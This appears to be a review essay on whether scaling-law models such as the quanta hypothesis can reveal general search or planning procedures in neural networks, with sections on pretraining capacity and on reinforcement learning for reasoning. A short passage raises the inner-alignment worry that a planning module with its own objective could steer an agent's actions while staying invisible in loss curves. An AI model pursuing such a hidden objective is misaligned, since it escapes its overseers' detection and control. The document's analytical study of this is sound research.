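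So a procedure that is useful in many cases but needs a lot of capacity may be learned only in large networks. Learning it also breaks the fixed order of the quanta sequence. In the example with 1,000 quanta, the network just above the switch has the planning module but lacks about 1,000 narrow skills that a slightly smaller network had. The average loss barely changes at the switch, which is defined as the point where both allocations give the same loss. The slope does change, because extra capacity now goes to skills from about rank 3,500 onwards instead of 4,500, so for a while each added unit lowers the loss about 30% faster. Anyone who trained models at sizes a factor of two apart would probably miss this change.

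This calculation assumes that training finds the best use of a network's capacity. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption in its theory and reports behaviour that fits it. The researchers mixed 320,000 invented biographies into ordinary web text and trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. For a given mixture, models below a threshold size recalled almost none of the biographical facts, while models above it recalled more than 60%. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. The basic rule that learning time is proportional to 1/p_k fails here, because the training time needed grew at least exponentially as the share of biographies fell.

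The jump has a simpler explanation than one large module, however. The biographies contain 1.6 million facts that appear equally often and take up roughly equal capacity, so they all become worth learning at about the same model size. In a second experiment, closer to the case of a general procedure, Gu and colleagues added problems on finding the slope of a line between two points, with four coordinates from 0 to 99. There are almost 100 million such problems, too many to memorize, and the same kind of threshold appeared.

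*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) studies how networks divide their capacity between tasks of unequal complexity. In its simplified networks, the value of a feature is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature contributes to that task, and a network of width N keeps the N most valuable features. A complex task depends on many features, each with a low value, so small networks leave them out even when they could represent a solution. A procedure that needs many features could therefore be learned one feature at a time as networks get wider, without a sudden switch.

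They checked part of this in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters by inserting two artificial tasks into the training text. One was modular addition, with random tokens standing for numbers. Only the larger models, given enough examples, learned to add pairs they had never seen. Smaller models also forgot more of a rare task while they trained on other text. The models did worse when the same number of examples came in bigger batches further apart. But the language-model experiments varied only frequency, so the evidence about complexity comes from the simplified networks.

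In 2026 Michaud suggested that mechanisms of this kind, which a network uses very widely, may lie outside the quanta account and may also matter most for safety. Average loss weights a mechanism by how often it helps to predict text, but if an agent's planning module has its own objective, as in the worry about inner alignment, the danger depends on which decisions go through the module. A module that lowered pretraining loss by only a thousandth of a bit could still choose every action the agent takes.

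### What a smooth curve can hide

Michaud also asked what happens to the scaling law if networks never learn some of the quanta. Suppose they work through the sequence in order but skip every M-th entry. For a network that has reached position n, the missing skills are those beyond n plus the skipped ones before it:

$$L_n=a+(b-a)\left[\sum_{k>n}p_k+\sum_{j\le n/M}p_{jM}\right].$$

Because the frequencies follow a power law, the skipped quantum at position jM has a frequency of M^−(α+1) times p_j. The second sum is therefore

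$$M^{-(\alpha+1)}\sum_{j\le n/M}p_j\approx M^{-(\alpha+1)}\left[1-\frac{(n/M)^{-\alpha}}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\right].$$

Putting the two sums together gives

$$L_n\approx a+(b-a)M^{-(\alpha+1)}+\left(1-\frac1M\right)C\,n^{-\alpha},$$

where C is the same constant as in the original law. The exponent hasn't changed. The floor is higher because no amount of scale removes the loss on the skipped skills, and the constant is smaller because one in M of the skills still ahead will never contribute to the decline. Measuring n by the skills actually learned changes the constant a little more and again leaves the exponent alone. It doesn't matter much which skills are missing, either. If each has an independent chance of 1/M of being skipped, the expected floor rises by (b − a)/M and the rest of the result is the same.

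With M at 10 and alpha at 0.083, the floor rises by about 8% of the difference between b and a. That rise would be easy to detect if anyone knew how predictable text is, but researchers estimate the floor and the exponent from the same fit, and such fits barely constrain the floor. If a family of networks permanently lacks a tenth of all skills, its loss curve therefore looks like that of a family that can learn every skill but is trained on slightly less predictable text.

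The skipped skills could have something in common, such as requiring a network to plan several steps ahead. If they are spread through the sequence in the same way, networks that can plan and networks that can't will have the same exponent.

A network could learn a general procedure without a visible change in its average loss. If the procedure saves one bit on one token in a thousand, the average loss falls by 0.001 bits, well below the typical error of the best formulas fitted to language models' losses. The loss on the tokens that need planning might drop abruptly, but researchers would see this only if they knew which tokens those were.

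The AlphaZero agents show that a system can make every choice through a general search procedure and still follow a power law. In Neumann and Gros's experiments, agents of every size used the same tree search, with 300 steps per move, in both training and play. Their playing strength in Connect Four and Pentago rose as a power of network size, and no one could detect the search from that curve alone. Programmers wrote the search and it runs outside the network, so the example isn't evidence that networks learn to search.

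### Would training favour search?

Scaling curves can't settle whether large networks are collections of heuristics, so some alignment researchers have tried to work out what training should produce. One argument, which goes back to Hubinger and colleagues, is that training favours compact solutions. A solution that needs fewer parameters leaves the others free to vary, so more settings of the network implement it and training is more likely to find one of them. If the tasks are varied, a network can do well with fewer parameters by using a few general parts instead of many specialised ones.

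Later versions of the argument include a reply to the objection that search is hopelessly slow. A good planner can first solve an easier version of the problem, with some of the constraints removed, and use the answer as a guide instead of listing whole plans and testing each one. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which the planner can use to decide which corridors to try first. This method produces heuristics for new problems, so search can be both general and efficient. Planning also breaks large problems into smaller ones that need planning themselves. A procedure that accepts any goal can be reused on each of them, and storing it once takes less room than storing a separate planner for every purpose.

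The reply is that gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a computation whose size is already fixed, rather than selecting for the shortest program. That computation has a limited number of layers and limited room for intermediate results. Search uses up both every time the network runs, and a set of stored responses may make better use of them. A short program that runs for a long time appeals to human programmers because it saves them time, but a transformer can do only a limited amount of computation before it must produce the next token. Those who make this reply accept exceptions. Randomly generated mazes have no regularities to store, so a network may need to search.

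The scaling models bear on one premise of the first argument, that capacity is scarce enough to favor compact solutions. Suppose a general procedure could do the work of one quantum in every hundred, at all ranks, and takes up as much space as a million ordinary quanta. In a network with room for 100 million quanta, the narrow versions would also take up a million places, so the procedure is worth its space by that size at the latest. In a network with room for ten billion, it would save 99 million places. A procedure of any fixed size eventually saves space if it keeps replacing the same share of a growing list of quanta. But this depends on the replaced skills really being instances of one problem, because no general procedure could replace a million unrelated facts. The value of alpha cannot establish whether the skills are related in this way.

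Defenders of the reply say that training puts little pressure on networks to be compact, but the quanta derivation of the parameter exponent assumes that limited capacity keeps the loss up. Where that assumption holds, a solution that saves parameters lowers the loss. Gradient descent still may not reach that solution, because if the parts of a search procedure are useless until they work together, training may get almost no signal for building them.

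The models don't cover the reply's stronger premise, which is about computation per prediction. They have terms for parameters, data and training steps, but none for how many operations a skill must perform in sequence. Two skills with the same frequency, benefit and number of parameters are interchangeable in the formulas, even if one is a lookup and the other needs a hundred sequential steps.

### Beyond pretraining

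A model that writes out its reasoning isn't limited to one pass through its layers, because it can read what it has written and continue from there. This greatly weakens the reply just described. But the scaling models describe only pretraining loss, so they don't cover written reasoning or reinforcement learning. According to *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning is the main source of recent progress in reasoning and coding models.

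Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, come closest to extending a skill-based theory to written reasoning. They treat reasoning as a random walk through a network of learned skills, in which the language model must apply the right skills to solve a problem. They cite the quantization hypothesis but build on an earlier model by two of the three, in which skills depend on prerequisites at lower levels. They use this framework to calculate the chance of success and the computation needed for several methods, such as a single chain of reasoning, a branching tree of partial solutions, or many independent attempts followed by a choice or a vote.

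Repeated attempts can greatly raise a model's success rate without giving it any new skill. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, a single attempt succeeds about 11% of the time. With 20 independent attempts and a reliable way to recognize a correct answer, the success rate rises to about 90%. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues recover two patterns seen in practice. Accuracy can rise linearly with the logarithm of the computation spent on reasoning, and reasoning can bring out an ability after larger models have stopped improving at it.

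The 20 attempts generate candidates and the final check compares them, so the whole system searches even if the network contains only narrow skills. This differs from a general search procedure inside the network, though the distinction is less clear when a model proposes alternatives, checks them and backtracks in its own text. A theory of pretraining loss can at most describe how reliable each step is.

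The quanta theory has hardly been extended to reinforcement learning. Neumann and Gros tested parts of it on AlphaZero, but said they knew of no complete model of scaling laws in any reinforcement learning setting. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) has since offered an explanation for language models that doesn't use quanta. In this account, training shifts probability towards reasoning strategies that work, and the reward follows one of two simple smooth curves over a limited range. The derivation uses a single training problem and assumes that the model improves only at choosing among strategies, not at carrying them out.

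Michaud has guessed that reinforcement learning may build new mechanisms instead of just adding more narrow ones, but most mechanistic studies so far suggest otherwise. *Select and Improve* found that reinforcement learning on mathematical reasoning mostly directs problems to reasoning patterns from pretraining and refines those patterns, although models also got better at chaining several complex steps. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) traced attention heads that became active after pretraining. It found that GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, made a few targeted changes that improved the use of existing pathways without building entirely new ones.

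*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tested the idea by steering the internal activity of models that had only been pretrained. Steering on about 5% to 12% of the tokens recovered most of the advantage of models trained with reinforcement learning. The pretrained models evidently already had the reasoning mechanisms, and reinforcement learning had taught them when to use them. Models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, however, seemed to have learned some new mechanisms.

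The most recent result is more favourable to the guess. In a controlled setting, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that the outcome depends on the expected number of groups of attempts that include a success with a new action. Below a threshold, training only strengthens what the model already tends to do. Above it, the model discovers the action and applies it under different rules. Close to the threshold, the result depends on chance. This resembles the quanta theory's rule that a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn a skill, except that here the examples are successful attempts rather than passages of text. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds and each group has eight attempts, about one group in 1,250 contains anything to learn from. The experiments covered one family of training methods and one kind of behaviour, switching after a failure, and the researchers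 could not yet run the test on a large pretrained model.
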